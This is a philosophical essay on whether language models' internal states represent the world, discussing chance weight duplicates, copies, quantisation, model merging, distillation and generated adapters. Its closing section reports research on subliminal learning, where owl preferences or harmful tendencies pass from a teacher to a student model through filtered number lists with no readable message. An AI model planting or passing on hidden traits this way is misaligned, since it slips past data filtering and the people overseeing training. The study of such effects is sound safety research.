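Researchers have run searches of this kind to find out how much of a neural network's success depends on gradient descent. Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, drew random weights until a network got every training example right. With few training examples, these networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) used the same "guess and check" method on small two-layer networks. Each had to imitate a reference network with two inputs and five hidden units, and the program accepted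 the first draw with an error of at most 0.01. It repeated the search 1,000 times for each training set size.

The chance of success falls quickly as the number of examples grows. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) estimates this chance from the number of draws a search needs, and compares it with the chance for a random function. If each example has two possible answers, a random function gets all n right with probability 1/2^n, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten examples and about 1 in a billion for thirty.

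Random networks, though, are more likely to compute some functions than others. A random function has a 1 in 8 chance of giving the same answer to every input, while the threshold unit with random weights has a 1 in 2 chance. The unit also has a 1 in 8 chance of matching AND on the four input pairs, compared with 1 in 16 for a random function. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* notes that the tendency towards constant answers can make random networks do worse than random functions when there are few examples. *Neural Redshift* (2024) argues that randomly weighted networks tend to compute simple functions, and that this is why those that fit the training examples often get new ones right too.

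Performance on new examples matters for content because Shea requires a system to achieve its result across a range of inputs and conditions. A network that passed its test by a fluke and failed on everything else would not qualify. The evidence on whether random search finds networks that meet this requirement is mixed, and it has sometimes produced networks that did poorly on new examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, think the conflicting results come from differences in the amount of training data. In their experiments on binary networks, the advantage of gradient learning over random search on new examples generally shrank as the training data grew.

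None of these searches comes close to finding a language model from scratch. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, quote a 2001 judgment that random guessing "cannot be viewed as a reasonable learning algorithm". They agree when the search starts from an untrained model, but they found that guessing works much better near pretrained weights.

In one experiment, researchers made 5,000 randomly changed versions of a model with about 1.5 billion weights, kept the 50 that scored best, and combined their answers by voting. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 58.8% to 76.4%, and from 79.8% to 87.1% for a model with 3 billion weights. On some tasks, most random changes helped. But the method did not improve a pre-trained model with 0.1 billion weights, and without pre-training, accuracy stayed near zero at every model size tested.

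A search around M2's weights would succeed as often as one around M1's, and the versions that survived would have a history of selection. Establishing what they had been selected for would take more work. Gan and Isola analysed the gains of a 3-billion-weight model in a similar run and found that the search had corrected the numerical answer to 12.3% of the problems. For another 19.0%, it had corrected only the format, because the original model had the right number but did not present it as the marking program required. Even a version of M2 selected for its high score might therefore gain only the function of presenting its answer in the required format, and no new function of representing quantities.

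### Why should one update make the difference?

Suppose M2 prints "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, goes through one small step of fine-tuning that changes none of its answers, and then prints "Sydney" again. If that step was enough to give the relevant state a function, the second answer is an error, but the first was not. The lucky AND unit is an even stranger case, because training can give it a function without changing any of its parameters.

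The small size of the change is not an objection by itself, because historical theories never held that content depends only on what is inside a system. But it is not obvious why a single update should be enough to give content to a system that had none.

Those who think content depends on history can reply that content comes in degrees. Shea says that stabilisation comes in degrees, since a behaviour may have a long record of success or hardly any. For M2, a longer record could also make a state's content more definite. Pattern F also appears for some descriptions of Brasília, so a short record of rewards leaves several interpretations open.

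| What has happened in training so far | What F could be about |
|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing yet |
| Rewards for "Canberra" when the prompt asks for the capital of Australia | Canberra, any planned inland capital, or the words "capital of Australia" |
| Also corrections when F leads to "Canberra" for a prompt about Brasília | Canberra, or the words "capital of Australia" |
| Also rewards for "Canberra" when the prompt asks which city Walter Burley Griffin designed | Canberra, or a longer list of wordings |

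After the first rewards, there may be no fact about whether F is wrong when it appears for Brasília, but after the corrections it is wrong. No single update takes F from having no content to having the same content as M1's F. Even in the last row, whether F tracks the city or the ways people write about it remains an open question, as it does for M1.

M2 can also gain content in some states but not others. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that only some states are grounded in the model that reaches M1's weights through pre-training alone. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning M2 on capitals might give it states about Canberra but none about whales. The content would not divide exactly by topic, though. If a pattern for cities in general helps with questions about capitals, training may give that pattern a function that it keeps when M2 answers a question about rivers.

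A partly tuned M2 could therefore print "Canberra is colder than Sydney because it is higher" even if the states that produce the city names have content and those that produce the explanation have none. Similarly, a child who repeats the sentence may know both cities without knowing what height has to do with temperature.

A critic can still object that some first update must give M2 content, however little. But M1 also started with random weights and changed through many small updates. Anyone who thinks training gave M1 content has to accept either that the content arrived gradually or that there was a first update that gave it some, so the puzzle is not peculiar to duplicates. M2 does complicate the puzzle, because it has its complete internal organisation before it has any history. People who credit content to organisation and people who credit it to history therefore have to disagree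 about M2 until its training begins, whereas both can say that M1 gained content gradually, since its organisation developed along with its history.

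## Does a copied weight file keep the original's content?

On most theories that deny content to M2, an exact copy of M1's weight file keeps M1's content. Like M2, the copy was never trained, but it has its numbers because M1 has them, and M1 has them because of training. Davidson's story rules out any such connection. Brown (1993) stresses in a note to *Swampman of La Mancha* that nothing must causally connect Swampman with the man he resembles. If something did, Swampman might inherit the man's intentionality (the property of being about things).

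Fred Dretske's theory makes it harder to argue that a copy keeps the original's content, because it ties content's role in explaining behavior to what an individual has learned for itself. Neither he nor Millikan discusses weight files, so the verdicts below are inferences from what they say about animals, cars and machines.

### What makes something a copy?

Millikan's theory traces functions through lines of copies, so she needed an exact definition of copying. Her 1984 book calls B a "reproduction" of A if it meets three conditions, which *Meaning naturalised* (2019), a teaching handout, summarises. First, B shares some property with A. Second, a law explains why they share it, though the law may hold only in particular surroundings, such as inside a working photocopier. Third, B's property depends causally on A's, so if A had been different in that respect, within some range, B would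 have been different to match.

An ordinary file copy meets these conditions for every number in the file, since a different number in M1 would have produced a different number in the copy. M2 has the same numbers as M1 but fails the other two conditions, because its numbers do not depend on M1's.

The definition also determines which file is a copy of which. According to the handout, mass-produced goods are copies of a prototype and not of one another. Similarly, if a thousand servers load M1 from one master file, each holds a copy of the master, not of the other servers' files. A change to the master before loading would have changed every server's file, whereas a memory fault on one server doesn't affect the others.

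A copy need not be exact. Developers often shrink a model by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation). Going from 16 bits to 4 leaves each weight with 16 possible values instead of 65,536. If the permitted values are a tenth apart, a weight of 0.41 becomes 0.4, as would 0.43, but 0.48 would become 0.5. The quantised file therefore reproduces each weight's value to the nearest tenth, but not its exact value. Millikan's definition allows for this because it applies to one property at a time.

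Rounding can also ruin a network. A threshold unit with trained input weights of 0.4 and 0.4 and a bias of −0.6 computes AND, because the sum is 0.2 when both inputs are on and negative otherwise. Rounding to whole numbers changes these values to 0, 0 and −1, and the unit never fires. On selection-based theories, the rounded unit can still have the function of firing when both inputs are on, and fail to perform it, because it is a copy of a unit that training shaped to do that. A unit that got the same values at random never fires either, but it isn't failing to perform a function.

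If function depends on history, a badly quantised copy of M1 that prints "Sydney" can be wrong about Australia's capital, but M2 cannot, even though it matches M1 perfectly.

A random process can still produce a real copy. A program could go through M1's file and, for each bit, flip a coin until the result matches. This would take two flips per bit on average, or about 2.56 × 10^11 for the whole file, which a computer could manage. Every bit in the new file comes from a coin flip, but the file is still a copy because if any bit in M1 had been different, the program would have flipped until it matched that bit instead. M2's bits might have come from the same coin without being compared to anything.

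| File | Match with M1 | Would it have been different if M1 had been? | Copy of M1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy | exact | yes | yes |
| Quantised copy | approximate | yes, if the difference survived rounding | yes, in its rounded values |
| Ordinary copy whose records are lost | exact | yes | yes, though nobody may be able to prove it |
| Chance match | exact | no | no |

### Do functions come with the numbers?

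Sharing M1's numbers for the right reason doesn't guarantee that a copy's states share the functions of M1's states. In a 1989 article, Millikan gave a rough account of how a thing gets a function, and Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) explain its two parts in *Millikan and Her Critics*. A thing has a *direct* function if it is a copy of earlier things that did something because of the copied properties, and it exists because they did it. It has a *derived* function if it comes from a device whose function is to achieve something by producing things like it.

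Kingsbury's *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* illustrates derived functions with Millikan's chameleon. On a green and brown surface, the chameleon's skin produces green and brown blotches in a pattern that perhaps no chameleon has shown before. The pattern is not a copy of earlier patterns, so it has no direct function. But the mechanism that produced it has the function of hiding the animal by matching the surface, so the pattern has the derived function of hiding the animal.

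A copy of M1 can get functions in both ways. If people copy M1 because it answers well, the copy exists because of what those same weights did before. Like the chameleon's skin, which matches its surroundings, a copying program has the job of matching the file it is given, so that the new file can do what the old one did. This second way also covers an automatic nightly backup, which runs regardless of how well the model has performed.

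The words that a copy prints are an easier case than its internal states. On the causal-historical theory, copying the file adds a link to the chain that connects M1's "Peano" to Peano. On Millikan's theory of words, as Grindrod applies it to language models, the copy inherits from M1 the history that gives M1's words their function.

More strangely, copies of M2 can have a function that M2 itself lacks. Suppose M2's owner finds that it answers questions well and therefore makes a hundred copies. M2 has no direct function, because nothing it did explains why it exists. But the copies exist because the numbers they share with M2 produced good answers. By Millikan's rough definition, they therefore have the function of answering well, although all 101 files are identical. Similarly, in Peters's example, a useful mutation has no function in the first animal to have it but does in that animal's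 offspring. As with the library that kept M2 for its geography, it is less clear what function any single pattern inside a copy has, because the owner copied the whole file.

A copy does not always belong to the same kind as the original. Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, discusses Millikan's comparison between a species and a model of car, the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. If Brazilian engineers designed a car that happened to be exactly like a Valiant, it would not be one, because the likeness would be a coincidence. But Matthen thinks that a perfect knock-off, copied from real Valiants and sold under the name, would not be a Valiant either, because a Valiant must have the manufacturer's brand as well as the right design.

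By the same reasoning, a stolen copy of M1 may not count as the company's product, but that doesn't mean it has lost M1's content. A pirated edition of *Moby Dick* is still about a whale, because a book's subject doesn't depend on who had permission to print it.

### When nobody knows where a file came from

A file with an unknown history is different from a file with no history, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a technician finds an unlabelled disk containing M1's exact weights, and the company that trained M1 has closed and lost its records. If someone copied the file from M1, it is still a copy, and the technician's ignorance of this does not change what the file's states represent.

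A chance match with a full-sized language model is so unlikely that the technician can be practically certain the file came from training. The origin of a very small network can be uncertain. Suppose a box contains 900 threshold units, each with three settings of +1 or −1. In 800 of them the settings are random, and in the other 100 a program trained them to 1, 1 and −1. About 100 of the random units will also have those settings, since one in eight does by chance. A unit picked from those that match is therefore as likely to be random as trained, and examining it can't improve the odds. On selection-based theories, there is still a fact about whether its bias has a function, but nobody will ever know it.

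Research on machine unlearning shows that the problem extends beyond chance duplicates. Unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model, for instance because someone wants their personal data deleted. One result is that training can reach the same weights with or without a given example, so the weights alone cannot prove whether the example was used.

A model with one weight, w, shows how this can happen. Let the error on an example x be (w − x)², so that its slope is 2(w − x). If the training examples are 1 and 3, the average slope is

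[2(w − 1) + 2(w − 3)] / 2 = 2(w − 2).

If both examples are 2, the average slope is also 2(w − 2). Starting from the same value, gradient descent changes w identically at every step in both cases, so the final w is the same. Nobody who has only the final w can tell whether 3 was in the training data. With large networks, researchers look for substitute examples whose combined effect on each update is the same or nearly the same.

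Both routes in this example involve training, so neither leaves the model in M2's position, but they can differ in ways that matter to a historical theory. Suppose M1's training text contained a single page about a schoolteacher called Peano, and training on other pages instead would have produced the same weights. On a causal theory of reference, whether M1 ever uses "Peano" to refer to the schoolteacher may depend on whether that page was in the training text. If the company has lost its training data, it can't find out by examining the weights.

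Historical theories imply that a model's content can depend on facts that no study of the model could reveal, and some readers will count this against them. Defenders can answer that many ordinary properties depend on history in the same way. Whether a banknote is genuine, for example, depends on who printed it, and a good enough forgery may be impossible to tell from a real note.

### Does each copy have to learn for itself?

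In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske requires the learning that connects a state to a movement to be the individual's own. Brown points out that, as a result, a state has no function yet when it first occurs in a creature, because it has no history of serving that creature. Dretske later applied the same requirement to duplicates, in his example of the whirlwind and the car.

Dretske held that the success of a creature's ancestors cannot stand in for the creature's own. He relied on a point that the philosopher Elliott Sober made in 1984, which Matthen explains with tigers. Suppose tigers once came with and without stripes, and the plain ones starved because their prey saw them coming. This explains why most tigers today have stripes. It arguably does not explain why any particular tiger has them, since that tiger inherited its stripes from striped ancestors and would have done so even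 if the plain tigers had survived. Dretske made much the same point about moths that dive when they hear a bat. Selection explains why such moths exist, he said, but a particular moth dives because of the nerves that its genes built.

A copy of M1 on a server seems to be in the moth's position. Its weights were already set when it arrived, and no answer it gave ever led to a correction. If the individual has to do the learning, the copy did not learn its connection between pattern F and "Canberra".

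But the two cases differ in an important way, because natural selection removed some tigers and left the others as they were, whereas training changed M1's own numbers, and copying passed on the changed numbers. In the earlier example, training moved the threshold unit's bias from 1 to −1 because this removed three mistakes. A copy of the unit has a bias of −1 because the trained unit does. If −1 had not removed any mistakes, the copy would have a different bias, whereas the tiger would have had its stripes anyway. So the kind of explanation Dretske wanted from learning, in which a state's usefulness explains how this very system is wired, is available for the copy too, although it starts one step earlier, with the original's training.

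A follower of Dretske can still insist that the explanation must come from the system's own experience. But that requires saying what the system is, and there are at least three candidates: the physical file, the running program and the whole line of files.

The physical candidate excludes too much. Developers normally train a large model on many machines. In one common arrangement, every machine holds all the weights, computes corrections from its own share of the text, and averages them with the other machines' corrections, so that all the machines make the same change. They end up with the same weights, though no single machine did all the learning. Saving the result writes another copy to a disk, and the machines' memory soon holds other data. If only the hardware that learned could have contentful states, hardly any model that people use would have them, and M1 would lack them just as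 its copies would.

An instance is a running program that handles one conversation. It loads the weights, processes the prompt and stops, usually without changing the weights. It has learned only what it picks up from the prompt, so treating the instance as the individual has the same consequence as treating the hardware as the individual.

That leaves the lineage, the series of weight settings that starts at random, changes during training and continues in the copies. This fits how we treat people. Millikan remarks that John tomorrow "will be a sort of copy of John today", which is why we can expect him to still be tall and good at mathematics. John doesn't have to relearn long division every morning to count as having learned it. His brain only has to preserve the results, and a file preserves the results of M1's training more exactly than any brain could.

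Unlike people, however, files can branch. Two copies of M1 can run at the same time, and if a hospital fine-tunes one and a law firm fine-tunes the other, each will learn things the other has not. It would then be odd to call them one individual, but a copy can inherit content without being the same individual as the original. Brown rejects the suggestion that Swampman is the dead man's closest successor, because Swampman would not have been that man if the man had lived. This objection does not apply to a copy of M1, which only has to share M1's content, as two printed copies of a novel share a story.

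Biological inheritance provides another reply to Dretske. A newborn's heart has the function of pumping blood, although it has never competed with another heart. It gets that function from the hearts of the baby's ancestors, as Kingsbury says of her own heart. Most selection-based theories extend this to representation, so a frog's first signal can represent a fly before the frog has caught anything. If a frog can inherit functions from ancestors that were only similar to it, an unused copy of M1 should be able to inherit them from a model with exactly the same weights.

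Dretske could accept part of this. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), he allowed that evolution can give an animal's senses the function of indicating things, so some of its states can represent without any learning. In 1988 he had denied that such inherited content explains what the animal does. On his view, a served copy might represent Canberra without that helping to explain why it prints "Canberra". I doubt even that restricted verdict, because the copy's wiring depends on M1's corrections in a way that the moth's wiring does not depend on other moths' deaths.

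### Weights made from other weights

Some models get their weights from other models without being copies of any of them. The simplest method is averaging. If a weight is 0.3 in one parent model and 0.7 in the other, it is 0.5 in the merged model. The merged weight depends on both parents, since raising either parent's weight by 0.2 would have raised it by 0.1. But it differs from both parents' weights, so by Millikan's definition it is not a reproduction of either, except where the parents' weights are the same.

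Averaging weights can work very well. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one pre-trained image model many times with different settings and averaged the resulting weights. In one version of the method, they started with the best model and added each of the others only if it improved accuracy on images held back for testing. Their largest merged model correctly classified 90.94% of the images in a standard test, a record at the time.

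Merging two models by averaging their weights can fail completely. Suppose two simulated frogs each have two units between their eyes and their tongue. In the first frog, unit 1 responds to flies on the left and unit 2 to flies on the right. In the second, the units' roles are swapped, and so are their connections to the tongue. Both frogs catch their flies. If we average their weights, both units respond equally to flies on either side, and both are connected equally to both movements of the tongue, so the merged frog can't tell left from right. Each of its weights comes from two histories of success, but the original weights succeeded only in combination with others that the averaging has changed. Developers usually merge models that started from the same pre-trained weights, partly because their units are more likely to correspond.

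The merged frog shows that a model doesn't keep the functions of trained weights just because it depends on them. No source applies teleosemantics to merged models, but Millikan's two routes suggest how it would apply. A successful merge can have a derived function, because people use the merging program to produce a model that does what its parents did. A merge that loses the ability has failed to perform that function. In the selective version of Wortsman and colleagues' method, the merged model also has a selection history of its own, because each addition stayed only if it improved the results. It is harder to say what any single pattern inside the merged model represents, since the pattern may have no counterpart in either parent.

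Networks can also generate weights for other networks. Text-to-LoRA, which Charakorn and colleagues presented in 2025, is a network that takes a plain-English description of a task and produces a LoRA adapter (a small addition to a frozen language model) for that task. It produces each adapter in a single pass, and the adapter is not trained afterwards.

Charakorn and colleagues trained generators in two ways. Some learned to reproduce the weights of existing adapters from descriptions of their tasks. On nine standard benchmarks, the reproduced adapters did about as well as the originals. Other generators were trained without existing adapters. The researchers attached each adapter the generator wrote to the language model, measured the model's errors on examples of the task, and used those errors to correct the generator. After training on 479 tasks, this kind of generator could write adapters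 that improved the language model's results on new tasks, though generally not as much as adapters trained on those tasks directly. The generators that had only learned to reproduce adapters did much worse on new tasks.

The two kinds of generator raise different questions about content. A rebuilt adapter is close to an ordinary copy, because if the original had contained different numbers, training would have pushed the generator towards those numbers instead. An adapter for a new task has no original, and no error on that task ever corrected either the adapter or the generator.

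Millikan's derived functions seem to fit this case well. Roloff explains them in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* using Millikan's example of honeybees, which dance to show others where nectar is. The mechanism behind the dance has the function of producing a dance that bears a certain relation to the nectar's location, and thereby sending other bees there. If the nectar is to the southeast, that particular dance has the function of sending bees southeast, even if no bee has danced quite that way before.

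In the bee dance analogy, the description corresponds to the nectar and the adapter to the dance. The generator's function is to get the language model to do the described task by producing an adapter that suits the description.

| | Honeybee | Adapter generator |
|---|---|---|
| What the producer responds to | the location of nectar | a description of a task |
| What it produces | a dance that fits the location | an adapter that fits the description |
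| The product's derived function | sending bees to that location | getting the language model to do that task |
| A failure | a dance that sends bees the wrong way | an adapter for naming capitals that makes the model name the largest city |

Roloff reports that Garson, who holds that things can get functions just by persisting because of their effects, finds derived functions inelegant. Roloff replies that a derived function is only the producer's ordinary function of bringing about a certain relation, described differently, so accepting one means accepting the other. Papineau has defended Garson's approach jointly with him, but still lists derived functions among the sources that teleosemantics can use.

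The choice between these theories makes little difference for a trained adapter, because training kept its weights for what they did, but it matters a good deal for a newly generated one. Nothing about the new adapter has persisted because of its effects, so without derived functions it would have no function until somebody tried it and kept it. Dretske's view is less favourable to it than to a file copy, because the copy inherits the results of learning about the subject, while the generator learned only how descriptions relate to adapters on other tasks.

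Derived functions do not help if the generator came about by chance. Roloff notes that a device without a function cannot pass one on to its products. A generator whose weights matched Text-to-LoRA's by coincidence would write the same adapters from the same descriptions, but on Millikan's theory none of the adapters would have a function when first written.

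## What can a model represent if it learned from another model or from generated data?

A model that learned from another model can represent the world if its training depended on the world at some point. The other model may have learned from people's writing, or someone may have checked its output against the facts. If neither happened, the new model still has a history of corrections, which the chance duplicate M2 lacks, so selection-based theories don't rule out that its states represent something. But those states would be about only the material it learned from. Philosophers have written very little about such models. The verdicts below apply theories that philosophers proposed for animals, human speakers and ordinary language models, and those philosophers might not accept every verdict.

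### How distillation works

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. To transfer what a large, slow network had learned to a smaller one, they trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for all possible answers, including the wrong ones.

The student's error is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the teacher gives answer x the probability p(x) and the student gives it q(x), the divergence is

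KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)],

where the sum runs over all the answers. It is zero when the two sets match and positive otherwise. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three next words are possible.

| Next word | Teacher, p | Student, q | p ln(p/q) | q − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.39 | −0.3 |
| Sydney | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.18 | +0.3 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

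The divergence is 0.39 − 0.18 = 0.21. The last column gives the slope of the error for each of the student's scores, which the student converts into probabilities. Gradient descent therefore raises the score for "Canberra", lowers the score for "Sydney" and leaves the score for "Melbourne" unchanged. The formula does not depend on which city is the capital, so if the teacher had given "Sydney" 0.7 and "Canberra" 0.2, the same calculation would have pushed the student towards "Sydney".

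Forward KL penalises a student for giving too little probability to any answer to which the teacher gives high probability. Reverse KL swaps p and q, which gives 0.23 here. It penalises the student for producing answers to which the teacher gives low probability, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains. Developers often use reverse KL in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) describes this method as increasingly common in post-training. It comes closer to what Dretske wanted from learning, because the student gets corrections on its own attempts, though the teacher still sets the standard.

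A teacher's small probabilities hold much of what it has learned. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a handwritten 2 but still gives the answer "3" a probability of one in a million and the answer "7" one in a billion. For another 2, these probabilities might be reversed. Such probabilities show which 2s look like 3s, but they are too small to have much effect on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide all the scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 20, and counting only these three digits, the first image becomes 54% a 2, 27% a 3 and 19% a 7.

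In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student then got 133 of the 1,010 3s in the test set wrong, mostly because a single number, its bias towards answering "3", was too low. When they raised that bias to the value that worked best on the test set, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s. Apart from that one adjustment, it had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. Similarly, a child who has heard that a zebra is like a horse with stripes can recognise one.

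### Matching the teacher or tracking the world?

On Papineau's formula, what a state represents depends on the end it serves, and the immediate end of distillation is to match the teacher. Suppose a pattern of activations in the student, G, makes "Canberra" more probable. G improves the match whenever the teacher also gives "Canberra" a high probability, so on a strict reading G is about what the teacher would print. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly concludes that the states of ordinary models are about word statistics and people's beliefs.

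A less strict reading draws on Coelho Mollo and Millière's distinction between a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, and an ultimate function it may serve by doing so, such as describing things accurately. A student model might likewise match its teacher by tracking cities. The student is usually smaller and has less room to memorise separate answers, so a state that works for many questions about Canberra is more useful to it.

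The two readings give different results where the teacher is wrong. Suppose a teacher names 95 of 100 capitals correctly. Training would not correct a student that reproduced all 100 answers, but it would push a student that knew every capital toward the teacher's five wrong answers. On the other 95 questions, training would treat the two students the same. Pure distillation therefore supports the strict reading more strongly than preference tuning does, because human judges can at least look up the answer.

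Developers can change this by training the student on the correct labels as well as the teacher's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues got significantly better results this way. Suppose the student in the table gives "Canberra" 0.4 and a mistaken teacher gives it 0.2. The teacher's probabilities push the student's score for "Canberra" down with a strength of 0.2, while the correct label pushes it up with a strength of 0.6. The score rises if the label has more than a quarter of the total weight. Hinton and colleagues generally found that a much lower weight on the labels worked best, so a student can still learn a confident teacher's mistakes. But they also found that a small student usually cannot match its teacher exactly, and that "erring in the direction of the correct answer" helps. With both targets, some of the student's states persist partly because they produce true answers.

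Millikan's account of copying offers another way for a student to acquire a standard of truth. The student's tendency to answer "Canberra" matches the teacher's and would have been different if the teacher's had been. By her definition, that makes it a reproduction, even if no weights were copied. If the teacher's tendency has the function of giving true answers, the student's can inherit that function. A student that reproduces the teacher's mistake about Sydney would then be wrong about Australia, whereas on the strict reading it has done what its training selected it to do. But the inherited function belongs to the tendency and is harder to extend to pattern G, because the student may reach the same answer through different steps.

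### Is a teacher model like a human witness?

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend language models' indirect connection to the world by comparing it with how people learn from others, for example about enriched uranium. A student model distilled from a language model would be one step further removed from the world. Human knowledge can pass through many people, so the extra step is not a problem in itself.

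Some links in the chain can pass words on without understanding them, as a photocopier does. A student model's words might refer to uranium even if its teacher's internal states represent nothing, as long as the teacher's words came from people who were talking about uranium.

A student model can become more accurate by learning from a teacher model as well as from labelled data. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network on labelled digits, and it made 146 errors on the test set. When they also trained it to match a larger network's probabilities, it made 74, nearly as few as the larger network's 67. Those probabilities contained information that the labels lacked about how the digits resembled one another.

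The comparison with testimony has a limit. A child who hears about uranium at school has held heavy things and seen metals, and can ask someone else if the lesson sounds wrong. A student model that learns only from a teacher's outputs has nothing to compare them with. Cojocariu objects that a language model borrows its connection to the world from human judges, and a distilled student would borrow that connection from another model. This matters a great deal to someone who thinks borrowed connections never give a model content. Someone who accepts them in people has less reason to object, provided the chain eventually reaches somebody who has dealt with the world. The chain does not reach such a person if M2 is the teacher.

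### Two students with the same weights

Suppose M1 and M2 each write a billion words, starting from an empty prompt and with the same random choices, so their texts are identical. Two student models, A and B, start with the same weights as each other. A trains on M1's text and probabilities, and B trains on M2's in the same order. Every weight update is the same, so A and B finish with the same weights, without any coincidence beyond the one that produced M2.

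This case differs from "Lucky Pre-Training", in which two models reached the same weights through different training. Here the students receive the same training, including every correction, and differ only in where the text came from. This case therefore separates Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions for referential grounding. M2 met neither condition when it first appeared, but B meets one because it has a history of selection.

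B's states persist because they had good results, so they can fail. If M2 usually answers "Canberra" and B begins to answer "Perth", training corrects B. M2 therefore sets the standard for B's mistakes, even though M2 cannot make mistakes itself on selection-based theories. Similarly, a stone on a beach is neither too heavy nor too light, but if traders adopt it as their standard weight, other weights can be wrong by comparison with it.

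B's states carry information about M2's outputs but none about Australia. If the capital had been Melbourne, A would presumably output "Melbourne", but B, like M2, would still output "Canberra". If distillation selects only for matching the teacher, each student's states are about its teacher's outputs, and neither student represents Canberra. If distillation can also select for tracking the world through the teacher, A can represent Canberra but B still cannot.

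On the causal-historical theory of reference, A's "Peano" leads back through M1 and its training text to Peano. B's leads back to M2 and stops there. Koch argues that design can keep a name's reference constant when a model has no intentions, but this does not help B. Its developers built it to go on using the name as its training text does, and M2's text used the name for nobody. (The empty prompt matters, because a user's question about Peano could have supplied a chain for his name.)

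Wheeler's theory gives a different result, since he thinks a model's words get their reference from what its designers wanted. Unlike M2, B has designers. If they wanted true answers about Italian mathematicians and built something that often gives them, B's words would seem to refer as well as A's do. Williams's deployment functions give the same result. If a quiz company trains both students to check answers, "Sydney" is a mistake whichever student gives it.

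| Theory | Student A, taught by M1 | Student B, taught by M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for matching the teacher | States about what M1 prints | States about what M2 prints |
| Selection for tracking the world through the teacher | Can have states about Canberra | None about Canberra |
| Causal-historical theory | "Peano" refers to Peano | "Peano" refers to nobody |
| Wheeler's appeal to designers | "Peano" refers, if they wanted true answers | The same |
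| Deployment functions | Right or wrong relative to its use | The same, if people use it for the same thing |

The selection-based verdicts on B show that a training history is not enough for content about the world. B has had exactly as much training as A, so a theory based only on corrections would have to treat them alike. But only A had a teacher whose answers depended on how things are.

### Traits that pass through numbers

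Distillation can also transmit traits that have no apparent connection with the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In their main experiment, first made public in 2025, they gave a teacher model a system prompt (an instruction that comes before every input) telling it to love owls and think about them all the time. They then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They collected 30,000 replies, threw out those that broke the required format, and kept 10,000.

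The student started as the same model without the system prompt, and Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned it on these lists. It then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the prompt showed no comparable change.

A tendency to give harmful answers also passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned another teacher on insecure code, which makes a model give harmful answers on many other subjects. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. The student still gave harmful or antisocial answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the control students.

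The numbers do not seem to contain a message that any model could read. When Cloud and colleagues put the owl teacher's lists into the student's prompt instead of training the student on them, the student's choice of animal did not change. The trait also did not pass reliably between different models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other and, according to an OpenAI developer, began from the same initial weights.

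A theorem in the same paper helps explain this. For example, suppose a teacher model has two weights, u and v, that both start at 0. Its score for "owl" is u + v, and its score for the number 285 is 2u − v. Training the teacher to favour owls moves both weights to 0.1, which raises its owl score to 0.2 and, as a side effect, its score for 285 to 0.1.

The student also starts with both weights at 0, and is trained only to match the teacher's score for 285. With squared error and a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves u to 0.04 and v to −0.02. The student's score for 285 now matches the teacher's 0.1, and its owl score has risen to 0.02, although it was never trained on owls. If favouring owls had lowered the teacher's score for 285, the student would have learned to lower its own, and its owl score would still have risen.

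The theorem applies to any teacher and student neural networks that start with the same weights. If the teacher takes one small enough step of gradient descent to reduce some error, a student that takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, will reduce the same error. This fails if the student's step is at right angles to the teacher's. If the score for 285 were u − v, for example, the teacher's training would leave it at 0 and the student would learn nothing. The guarantee also fails when the starting weights differ, because the student's step then mostly reflects that difference. Cloud and colleagues note that their language-model experiments used many steps and filtered text, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

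### How robust is the effect?

Other researchers have confirmed that the effect exists, but it varies widely. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found it in Qwen and Gemma models but saw almost none in Ministral. The effect was largest for politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher with a strong preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. When the preference was for elephants, dogs or tigers, the training made Qwen less likely to name that animal.

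Shared starting weights help a great deal but are not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students and counted those whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students passed, and among those the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and were trained on text in a different order, 19% passed, still far more than chance would produce, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and architectures. The strongest transfer between different small models often came after long training that had damaged their command of language.

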